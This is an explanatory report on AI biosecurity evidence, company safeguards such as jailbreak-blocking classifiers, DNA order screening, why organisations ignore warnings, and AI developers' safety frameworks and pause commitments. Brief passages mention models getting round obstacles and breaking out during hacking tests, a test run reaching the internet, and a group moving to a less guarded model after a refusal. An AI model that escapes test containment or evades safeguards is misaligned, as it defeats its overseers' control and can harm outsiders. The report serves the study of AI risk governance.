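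The trial is weaker evidence against AI's usefulness than its headline result suggests. So few people finished that Hong and colleagues estimate the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval ranges from a success rate three quarters lower with AI to one 2.6 times as high. The group with AI also did better on four of the five individual tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. An unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though it could not rule out that AI had no effect. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

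*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines the participants' notebooks and chats from the DNA assembly task and suggests that bad advice was part of the problem. The original study had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials, and only 12 of them succeeded, which made poor lab skills seem like the main obstacle. But many had ordered wrong pieces along with the right ones and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right pieces and the right method, so the success rate for the hands-on part could be as high as 41%, about twice what the original count implied. The models of 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, but nobody has yet published a repeat of the full trial with them.

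After seeing the results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters cut their median estimate of the yearly risk of a major human-caused outbreak from 0.3% to 0.2%. They expected 7% of people with AI to succeed if the study were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. Those figures may be too low, because many of the failures came from errors that newer models avoid.

Their starting estimate of 0.3% is also surprisingly low. They gave it after o3 had matched the virologists, and the median expert in the earlier survey had said the risk would be 1.5% if that happened. The two panels had different members and used slightly different definitions, so the comparison is rough. But it suggests that experts may consider an AI passing a test more dangerous when they imagine it than after it has happened.

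### Why a computer-based study found much more

In the same month as the laboratory results, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that AI helped beginners a great deal. Their 57 participants answered difficult biology questions or wrote code, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Accuracy was about 5% for participants with only the internet and just over 17% for those with AI, or roughly three and a half times as high. The researchers reported that participants with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

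Beginners with AI scored 27.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 5.1% for beginners without it and 22.2% for experts, who had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The models alone often scored higher than the beginners using them, which suggests that many beginners did not know when to trust the models' answers.

The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. In Zhang and colleagues' study, ten people worked through a series of written and multiple-choice tasks, and the other 47 typically did one coding task each. That design could show whether AI helps a beginner reach correct answers, but reaching them is only the start of an experiment. The laboratory trial included spilled samples, dead cells and misread instructions, so it was closer to what a would-be attacker would face, but its result was much less precise.

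Neither study tested an entire attack. The laboratory trial supplied the equipment and materials and split the work into separate steps. The studies also provide little evidence about people who already have some training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out that such people can ask more precise questions and judge the replies, so they may gain more from AI. In a post for METR (2026), one of the laboratory trial's authors calls for studies of experts but warns that these will be much harder to run.

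The need for tacit knowledge may also protect people less in future. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on attackers' inexperience. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tested AI agents on practical molecular biology, including a task with a laboratory robot, and found that they matched or exceeded experts. If robots do more of the bench work, a beginner's lack of manual skill will matter less.

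### Safeguards before proof

Anthropic had to decide on safeguards before any of these results existed. Its safety framework, which a later section examines, requires stronger protections, known as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), once a model could significantly help people with a basic science background obtain or use biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, was well below that threshold but had improved on related tests. After its release, Anthropic decided to have the protections ready for its next top model, whether or not that model proved to need them.

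That model was Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the model did clearly better than its predecessor on some of the tests, and that some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. Anthropic "could not rule out" that the model crossed the threshold, though it had not established that it did. The company switched the protections on and kept the option of removing them if further tests showed they were unnecessary.

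The most important protection is a set of classifiers, separate AI models that check a conversation as it happens and block a narrow range of content, at first only about biological weapons. They are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which work reliably on almost any question. Anthropic worried less about the model revealing a single fact, because building a weapon would take many questions over a long period. It also monitors conversations afterwards, pays outsiders who report jailbreaks, and tries to fix the flaws they find within days or weeks. Anthropic also makes the model's weights, the numbers that define it, harder to steal, because a thief could run the model without the classifiers.

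OpenAI took a similar step two months later, in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks. It treated the agent as having "High" biological capability, which OpenAI defines as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could do this. In June, OpenAI had said that it was not acceptable to "wait and see" whether an attack happened before deciding on safeguards, as quoted in BABL AI's *OpenAI Unveils New Safeguards as AI Nears 'High' Capability Threshold in Biology*. The agent's safeguards, listed by Fortune (2025), included refusals, blocking rules, monitoring and expert review of suspicious requests.

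The main drawbacks of the safeguards are the extra computing power they need and false positives, in which a filter blocks a legitimate scientist. Anthropic called the extra computing "moderate" and said false positives were inevitable but would affect only a narrow range of conversations. It gave no figure for either, so outsiders can't easily judge whether the safeguards are worthwhile. To limit the damage to research, the company lets organisations that pass its checks apply for exemptions.

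It is also uncertain how much the safeguards achieved. In the computer-based study, 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. This is limited evidence against ASL-3, because only 11% of participants used Opus 4 and the tasks were test questions, some of which the classifiers may never have been meant to block.

### Where models stood in late 2026

By the autumn of 2026, little doubt remained about the lower threshold. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treats the model as capable enough to need protections against helping with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The company's higher threshold concerns novel weapons, and in November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that tests for the threshold would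 give advance warning of a sudden jump in capability.

Other developers draw different conclusions from similar uncertainty. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection, 2026) describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, with help from either Beam or the Chinese model Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but it also says that the results were not statistically significant and that one was an extreme outlier. A trial that small could easily miss a real effect, so it is weak evidence that there is none. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

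There is also some evidence of what people try to do with these models. According to *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in September that over about nine months it had stopped five projects that could have supported biological weapons. In two of them, researchers wanted help making dangerous viruses more capable. The company said the cases were not evidence of an imminent threat. In *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), the biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz said nobody could tell from the cases whether the research had any link to a weapons programme. All of the research was on germs that already threaten public health, so studying them was not suspicious in itself.

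When Claude refused to help one of these groups, the group took its request to another company's model with weaker safeguards. Anthropic did not say whether that model answered.

### Twenty years of screening DNA orders

Anyone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence needs the DNA, and many laboratories buy it from companies that make it to order. A company can screen an order by comparing the sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checking who the customer is. Screening works no matter which AI model the customer used, and would also catch some people who used none.

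*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (2023) reported that experts had known since 2006 that every DNA supplier should screen its orders, but that many still did not. The larger companies did, and were asking the government to set a minimum screening standard in law, according to *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023). A presidential order in 2023 aimed to make federally funded researchers buy only screened DNA.

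Screening nevertheless remained voluntary for another three years. 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that the American government published a binding policy on 5 November 2026. It requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from approved suppliers that check customers and orders. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, so it will not be fully in force until October 2027.

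Biosecurity experts welcomed the policy but listed several gaps. It does not apply to researchers without federal money, and Kevin Esvelt of MIT thinks that exempting pieces shorter than 50 base pairs gives people a way to evade it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that it covers new benchtop machines but not the many older ones that laboratories already own. The agency in charge, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has a great deal of work and not enough money to do it.

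Closing the largest gap would require a law. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* notes that one has already been drafted. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) finds that mandatory screening has support in both parties and in the industry, but that Congress is gridlocked. Hopkins thinks American rules could spread abroad because foreign suppliers want access to American customers.

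Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80% of suppliers to be screening orders by 2030. Even then, up to one supplier in five might not be screening, and an attacker needs to find only one of them, so they also want to keep outsiders from learning which suppliers would let a dangerous order through.

Judged by the five questions, governments have had a specific, credible forecast and a worthwhile safeguard for two decades, and have done too little. No epidemic has followed, so this is not yet a failure of response in the full sense. It would become one if somebody caused an epidemic with DNA that a screening company would have refused to sell. The experts' reassuring figure of 0.4% does not describe the present, because they assumed both mandatory screening across the major economies and safeguards on every leading model.

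### Sound or lucky?

The absence of an attack is weak evidence of whether Anthropic was right to act, because such attacks are rare with or without safeguards. The laboratory trial is better evidence. It used models without classifiers, so classifiers cannot explain why so few participants succeeded. The trial suggests that the models of mid-2025, including Opus 4, would not have enabled many beginners to make a virus. If Anthropic had forecast that they would, the forecast would look like a false alarm.

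But Anthropic had said only that it did not know, which was true. METR reports that the trial took a four-person team over a year and cost $1.9 million, and that four new leading models came out while it was running. The results appeared nine months after Opus 4 and did not rule out a large effect. A company that waited for proof would have sold the model without the extra protections for those nine months and still not had an answer. Since classifiers probably take months to build, METR advises companies to develop them before a trial shows an urgent need.

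Nobody has published the few numbers needed to judge whether the decision was worth its cost. Suppose the filters wrongly interrupt 2,000 scientific conversations a day, and each interruption wastes half an hour of a researcher's time, worth $40. That would cost about $29 million a year, and computing might bring the total to $60 million. Now suppose that a model that really can help beginners raises the yearly risk of an epidemic by the experts' 1.2 percentage points, and that one company's safeguards remove a quarter of the increase. The safeguards would save 300 lives a year on average, worth $3 billion at $10 million each. They would therefore be worth their cost if there was more than a 2% chance that the model had crossed the threshold.

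The result depends heavily on what other companies do. If attackers can switch to an unprotected model that is nearly as good, one company's safeguards might remove only a fortieth of the added risk, and the break-even probability would rise to 20%. The group that left Claude for another model is a reason to take this possibility seriously. The risk of switching is also a reason to screen DNA orders, since attackers cannot avoid that screening by changing chatbots.

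Critics also doubt the size of the risk. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that the research on it was young and often speculative. If the experts' estimate of 1.2 points is ten times too high, the break-even probability also rises to 20%, even with the more effective safeguards. Counting a refusal as half an hour of lost time may also understate its harm, because some of the blocked scientists could be working on vaccines. Gronvall would like more funding for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help against natural epidemics too.

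"Cannot rule out" was a sound reason for the safeguard in May 2025 because test results were rising towards a threshold that Anthropic had set in advance, and because the safeguard was narrow and easy to remove. "Cannot rule out" would be a poor rule by itself, since hardly any danger can be ruled out and a company that applied it to everything would block much of biology. Anthropic had also planned around its own tests of each model rather than a date. A company that relied on the experts' median date of 2030 or later would have had no safeguard ready.

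Anthropic was lucky that a safeguard with fairly small drawbacks was available. If the only way to reduce the risk had been to withhold Opus 4 altogether, the same evidence would have been a much weaker reason to act.

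## Why accurate warnings went unanswered

The table applies the five questions from the first section to the seven cases. A dash means that an earlier "no" made the question unnecessary. The table leaves out election deepfakes because that forecast was mostly a false alarm.

| Case | Specific forecast on record? | Reached someone with authority? | Credible at the time? | Worthwhile action available? | Enough done in time? |
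|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chatbots and delusions | Yes | Not in 2023, but by April 2025 | By April 2025 | Yes | No |
| Tumbler Ridge shooting | Yes, about one person | Yes | Disputed, probably yes | Yes | No |
| AI-assisted cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, except for the poorest victims | No |
| Break-ins during tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
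| Speed of AI progress | Not for 2026 | – | – | – | – |
| Biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes, though uncertain | Yes | AI companies yes, governments not yet |

In each failure of response, the people who had the warning could have taken at least one small step, such as keeping an older model in use for a few more days or checking that a test environment was offline. Much of the harm would fall on people outside the organisation that had to take the precaution. In most cases, nobody had to respond by a set date.

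Leaders knew more about some warnings than others. OpenAI's leaders reportedly discussed the Tumbler Ridge account and decided against calling the police, whereas the leaders who restarted hacking tests in July 2026 did not know how significant a team's findings in May had been. Delays ranged from weeks inside one company to two decades for DNA screening, which needed many governments and suppliers to act.

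### Limited attention

In a 1971 essay on organisations that have too much information, the economist Herbert Simon argued that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". On this theory, organisations are most likely to miss a warning when they receive a great many, and sending more will not help. The theory fits the volunteers who maintain open-source software well, since several asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. It does not fit Tumbler Ridge, because about a dozen employees reportedly debated that one account, which is a lot of attention for a single user.

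The management scholar William Ocasio developed Simon's idea in *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm* (1997). He argued that managers attend to the issues their situation presents, and that an organisation's structure largely determines which issues those are, through its meetings, agendas and required reports. A warning can therefore be widely known among staff and still have no effect, because no procedure brings it into the decision.

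OpenAI's April 2025 update is a good example. The company had researchers studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but its release procedure did not require their findings. The theory also fits the July outage, when the leaders in charge did not have all the information from May. It is a much weaker explanation for the delay over DNA screening, where there were official channels and even a presidential order.

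Simon's theory suggests that an overloaded organisation needs someone to filter its warnings, while Ocasio's suggests that one with a missing channel needs a rule that puts certain warnings on the agenda.

### Dangers that build up or become familiar

The British sociologist Barry Turner studied public inquiry reports on accidents, including the 1966 disaster at Aberfan in Wales, where a heap of colliery waste slid onto a school and nearby houses and killed 144 people. In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), Turner described an "incubation period", often of several years, in which events that contradict an organisation's beliefs about its hazards accumulate without anyone noticing or understanding them. Different people hold different pieces of evidence, insiders dismiss complaints from outsiders, and work on a familiar danger distracts people from a less familiar one.

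Before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the police knew about the household and OpenAI knew about the conversations, which fits Turner's theory. The theory also fits the release tests of 2025, which dealt mostly with malicious users and did not measure sycophancy. It fits sexual deepfakes poorly because journalists and lawyers described the danger publicly almost from the start.

Organisations can shorten an incubation period by telling one another about near misses, but few countries have a reliable system for this. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment relied on public information, so it may have missed some.

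Diane Vaughan, an American sociologist, explained how people can see a danger sign repeatedly and learn to accept it. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) examines the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven in January 1986, after rubber seals in a booster rocket failed in cold weather. Engineers had found damage to the seals after earlier flights, analysed it and judged it acceptable. Each safe return made further damage easier to accept. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, the engineers and managers mostly followed the rules and hid nothing, so an investigator who looked only for misconduct would miss the cause.

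According to Vaughan's theory, people take a danger sign less seriously each time it recurs without harm. The break-ins during tests fit this closely. Developers had been publishing examples of models getting round obstacles since 2024, and had kept testing because no outsider had been harmed. But the theory does not explain why OpenAI was still applying the same rule for calling the police in June 2025, after the Florida State shooting had killed two people.

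Turner and Vaughan started with disasters and worked backwards. Any large organisation produces odd events, most of which lead to nothing, so an investigator who knows the outcome will usually find some that seem to lead up to it. Vaughan had NASA's internal records, but much of the evidence on the AI cases comes from the companies' own accounts. These theories suggest where to look, but they do not prove why a particular company failed to act.

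### How voters reward preparation

Incentives, unlike lack of attention, can often explain why people discuss a warning and then decline to act on it. Some of the best evidence comes from American disaster policy. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) asked whether voters reward a president's party for preparing for disasters or for paying people afterwards. They combined records of votes, federal spending and disaster damage for nearly all of the country's 3,141 counties over the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Relief spending included payments to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness spending included flood control and earthquake planning. They compared each county with itself at other elections, so that permanent differences between counties could not produce the result, and they also removed nationwide swings.

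Voters rewarded spending on disaster relief. Increasing it from $1 to $10 per person in a county gained the president's party about 0.8 percentage points there, or one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. Its estimate was slightly negative, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.34 to 0.07, compared with an estimate of 0.45 for relief on the same scale.

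Preparedness was still a very good investment. A 1% increase over two election periods cost $6.7 million and reduced damage in the next period by 0.105%, or $49.4 million. Each dollar therefore saved about $7.37 in a single period, and about $15 over the life of the investment. The estimate is rough, since its standard error implies savings of anywhere from about $1.60 to $13 per dollar in a single period. It is also an average, so the next project might save less. Despite the estimated return, the federal government spent about sixteen times as much on relief ($3.05 billion a year) as on preparedness ($195 million a year).

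In the study, only relief paid directly to individuals won votes. Relief that went to whole communities, such as money for clearing debris, did not, and neither did preparedness, even when a project began and ended within one presidential term. These results suggest that something other than the short-sightedness named in the study's title explains how people voted.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) argue in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* that voters do value prevention. In their national surveys, a large majority wanted more spending on it even if that meant a trade-off, and respondents rewarded candidates more for prevention than for relief. Ballot measures on disaster prevention were also as likely to pass as other measures. Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters may not hear about prevention, whereas relief follows an event already in the news.

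Both studies can be right, because survey respondents are told about the choice, while a voter in an ordinary election may never learn that a government strengthened a levee. If so, officials who prepare quietly will gain little, but they could gain more by publicising their work.

Nobody has repeated the county study for AI policy, but the rules on sexual deepfakes are consistent with its findings. The American laws dealt with images that somebody had already made or published, and the EU's ban on the tools that make them came last. However, free speech law may explain much of that order.

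### Costs, competitors and blame

Preparation is also less attractive when one organisation pays and others benefit. The water company in the section on cyberattacks would have lost money on a patch that saved twice its cost, because most of the saving would have gone to its customers. Similarly, a DNA supplier pays to screen orders and may lose customers to a supplier that does not, while everyone benefits from avoiding an epidemic. This may be why the larger suppliers asked for a legal minimum for screening.

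Competition between AI developers can have the same effect even if they all believe the forecast. Suppose an extra month of testing would save each developer $30 million in expected lawsuits and lost customers. The delay would cost a developer $10 million if its rivals also tested for a month, but $60 million in lost sales if they didn't, so each will test only if it expects the others to. A more alarming forecast would change this only if it raised the expected saving above $60 million, whereas a rule requiring all the developers to test would cut the cost to $10 million.

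Developers have sometimes accepted a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in April 2026, and in 2025 OpenAI added biological safeguards two months after Anthropic did. But Mythos Preview was well ahead of the trend, so holding it back is weak evidence of what a developer would do with a rival close behind.

Fear of blame can encourage delay too. Officials have to answer for the expense of an unnecessary precaution, but if they wait along with everyone else and harm follows, they can share the blame. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency told Healy and Malhotra that the agency had shifted towards relief partly because of criticism after the Loma Prieta earthquake and Hurricane Andrew. That criticism had focused on failures to help victims after the disasters.

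Lawsuits make it expensive to ignore a warning, but a written warning is also useful to a plaintiff, so a cautious company may discourage its staff from writing one.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

People who pass on warnings have to consider their own jobs. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine the break-in.

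OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose its specific reasons.

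The researchers gave their account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, published on 8 October. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, say they acted within the company's norms at the time. They also deny leaking a story about models that are harder to monitor. Each described a different reason for the dismissals:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job.
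- Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, she had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes.
- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. He said he believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

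Outsiders cannot decide between these accounts without seeing the policies and the messages. An AI company has good reason to protect confidential information, and working on safety does not exempt anyone from its rules. The letter says that policies for the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time". If so, Korbak may not have known what was allowed, but that uncertainty would also have been a reason to check.

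Even if OpenAI acted properly, the dismissals could slow the next warning. An employee who doesn't know which conversations with outside evaluators could get her fired will probably have fewer of them. Korbak and colleagues say their former colleagues have become afraid to speak, though nobody has measured this. Staff were willing to speak before, when 394 of them signed a petition on pacing AI development. The letter includes a request for OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups, which would help whether or not the company acted properly.

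Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, reports that twenty House Democrats later asked OpenAI to protect whistleblowers. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, argues that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. METR's detailed public report on the break-in is a partial exception, but OpenAI had invited METR in.

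### Good reasons to wait

Waiting can be the right decision if better information is on its way. Suppose a $100 million safeguard would save $4 billion if a harm occurred. Experts think the probability of the harm is either 8% or zero, and consider the two equally likely. Buying the safeguard now would save $160 million on average, for a net gain of $60 million. But if a one-year study could show which figure is right, an official could wait and buy the safeguard only if the probability was 8%. The official would then have an even chance of a net gain of $220 million, or $110 million on average.

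Waiting is therefore better in this example unless the delay reduces the safeguard's protection by more than about 31%. Being able to cancel can make buying now better even when the loss is smaller. If the delay reduced the protection by a quarter, waiting would be worth $70 million, but buying now would be worth $85 million if the official could cancel after a reassuring study and recover half the cost. This is one reason Anthropic's removable safeguards were easier to justify than a permanent measure would have been.

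Officials also have to reject most of the warnings they receive. Buying a $100 million safeguard for each of 300 warnings would cost $30 billion, while investigating each one for $1 million would cost $300 million. A small inquiry is often the right first response, and an official who orders one has not ignored the warning.

Rules made too early can also fail to address the problem they were meant for. Most American state laws on election deepfakes, for example, did not cover lies about the voting process. Once a rule is in force, companies organise their work around it, and legislators may be slow to revisit a subject they think they have dealt with.

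The International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio first published in January 2025, calls the problem an "evidence dilemma". AI can advance faster than researchers can study its effects. Governments that act early may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary, while those that wait for strong evidence may be unprepared when the harm arrives. The laboratory trial with beginners is an example, because Anthropic had to decide on its safeguards long before the results came in.

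The dilemma is real, but it does not excuse most of the failures in the table. Nobody needed more research to know that an organisation should remove a forgotten digital key, or that a hacking test should not have an open internet connection.

### The case for resilience

Another approach is to depend less on forecasts. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue for resilience, which broadly means society's ability to limit damage and recover from it. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, so they do not think society can rely only on making models safe or keeping them from people who would misuse them.

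Kapoor and colleagues also think human and organisational change will limit the pace of AI's effects more than technical progress will. They criticise people who note that slowness and then stop the discussion. If clinical trials hold up new drugs, for example, Kapoor and colleagues want to ask how to speed them up. They still want early warnings, and plan regular tests of whether AI agents can carry out open-ended research. In the first results, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

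Resilience is attractive mainly because much of it is useful whichever forecast proves right. A patched computer, for example, is safer from human hackers as well as from AI. But resilience requires preparation, so the same poor incentives discourage it. Organisations had neglected basic computer security, a form of resilience, for years before the attacks of autumn 2026. Slow organisational change is also a reason to start early, because the people who must adapt to AI must also build the defences.

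Calling resilience "neglected" understates the money it is attracting. The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience", according to Woollaston (2026) in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*. But that money still has to be turned into working defences, and Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that America's critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard it against the risks.

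### Telling a justified wait from inertia

Someone with a good reason to wait should be able to say what would end the wait, such as a particular finding or a date on which she will decide with whatever evidence she has. "We need more research" is not enough, because it is nearly always true. Finland's concern that a ban on nudification tools would delay other amendments to the AI Act is a better reason, because it would no longer apply once the amendments passed. A date for considering the ban separately would make it stronger still.

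Waiting for more evidence is justified only if somebody is collecting it. A developer that waited for figures on chatbots and delusions without examining its own chatbot's conversations does not meet this condition. The deadline for a decision also has to allow for the time it takes to build a safeguard. If a safeguard takes two years to build and the harm could arrive in three, waiting more than a year risks a period without protection.

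An organisation's actions under uncertainty are often more informative than its reasons. Anthropic began preparing stronger protections before it knew whether its next top model would need them, to limit the harm if it was wrong. OpenAI also faced uncertainty but took no such precaution, and resumed its hacking tests without running a monitor it already had.

New evidence should also prompt organisations to review their earlier decisions. The World Internet Conference recommends that governments regularly reassess their priorities as AI's abilities and the evidence change. The Florida shooting gave OpenAI a reason to review its imminence rule. A company that reviewed the rule and kept it for stated reasons would have had a better defence than one that left it in place without reviewing it.

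A stated deadline is only a sign of good faith, because people can miss it. In September 2026 a run reached the internet, and OpenAI took far longer to stop it than the 30 minutes it had set for severe alerts a month earlier.

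## What AI developers' safety frameworks commit them to

Some AI developers have published safety frameworks, policies that set out in advance which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. The early frameworks relied on if-then commitments of the form "if a model can do X, the company will have safeguard Y in place or will not proceed." Since 2023, developers have kept most of the conditions but loosened some of their commitments on what to do when those conditions are met.

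### The parts of an if-then commitment

A usable commitment has five parts: a capability threshold, a test of whether a model has reached it, a safeguard, someone who decides, and a consequence if the safeguard is not ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, is clear about the threshold, the safeguard and who decides. For example, it calls for the ASL-3 protections, which Anthropic switched on in 2025, for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and then inform the board.

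The tests for whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the consequences if it has, are less definite. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give much detail on the tests. Outside two special cases, it promises only to "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer.

The first version of Anthropic's policy, in September 2023, had more specific tests. They were meant to leave a margin of about sixfold growth in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) before a model reached the threshold. A year later, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one field had not been designed to establish that margin, and that its methods could not predict one with confidence. It had also finished a round of tests three days late. The October 2024 version replaced the fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold, and lengthened the interval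 between full assessments from three months to six. Anthropic dropped the margin, a small forecast written into the policy, because it could not make that forecast reliably.

### What developers promise about pausing

Anthropic's 2023 policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required it to pause training temporarily if its models outgrew its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. The commitments were voluntary, and each company chose its own thresholds.

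Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic (2026) ended that commitment on 24 February 2026, when it announced a complete rewrite of the policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company dropped its promise to pause and turned some planned safeguards, such as very strong protection against theft of its models, into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place. In exchange, it promised regular reports on the overall risk from its models and a public list of safety goals.

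Anthropic reasoned that the danger depends on what every developer does. It argued that if one company stopped to build safeguards while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

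In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz criticized Anthropic for giving up on hard barriers to release and relying instead on arguments that the company itself found reasonable. But he thought that breaking the commitment openly showed more integrity than breaking it silently later. Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but many people had understood the old version as a promise to pause even if nobody else did.

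Anthropic's argument is a good reason for an exception, but the company changed the default. It could have kept the promise to pause and suspended it once a less careful rival was about to overtake. That would have left Anthropic having to show why it should continue. Under the current policy, someone who wants a pause has to show that one of two special cases applies:

- Anthropic has a very capable model, or will have one imminently, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
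- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

Neither case covers a close race in which some competitors are careless, which is the situation that worries Anthropic most.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, rated models from "low" to "critical". The company would release a model only if it rated "medium" or below with safeguards in place, and would continue developing it only if it rated "high" or below. The April 2025 version has two levels. A model at "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at "Critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI promised to halt development at "Critical" until it had specified those safeguards. Under this version, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk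 system without comparable safeguards, as long as it says so publicly and the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. In August 2026, eWeek reported in a headline that OpenAI's models had reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking. OpenAI paused some of its training that month, and Axios reported that the company would rewrite its safety rules.

Google DeepMind had promised less to begin with. Its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 says that if a model sets off an alert and the available safeguards are inadequate, the response may include pausing release or further development.

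| Framework | Promise about pausing | Exception for rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Pause training if safety procedures fall behind | Could revise the policy |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Delay in two special cases | Built into both cases |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Halt development at "Critical" until it has specified safeguards | May adjust if a rival releases without comparable safeguards |
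| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | May put release or development on hold | May depend on whether others adopt similar rules |

Every later framework in the table makes some allowance for what rivals do. All three companies could therefore keep their commitments and still continue developing AI, each citing the others' actions as justification.

### Observed and expected abilities

Most if-then commitments depend on an observed ability. The company builds a model, tests it and compares the result with the threshold. This works if the safeguard is ready or quick to add. If the safeguard takes a year to build, a company that waits for the test result has to hold back a finished model for a year or release it without the safeguard. Under a commitment that depends on an expected ability, the company can start the work earlier, but someone has to make a forecast and act on it.

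Developers of the most advanced AI models can choose to sign the safety and security chapter of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, as a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. A developer that signs it sets its own risk tiers and lists the safeguards each tier would need. It also has to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on surveys and combined forecasts. The developer has to explain the assumptions behind it.

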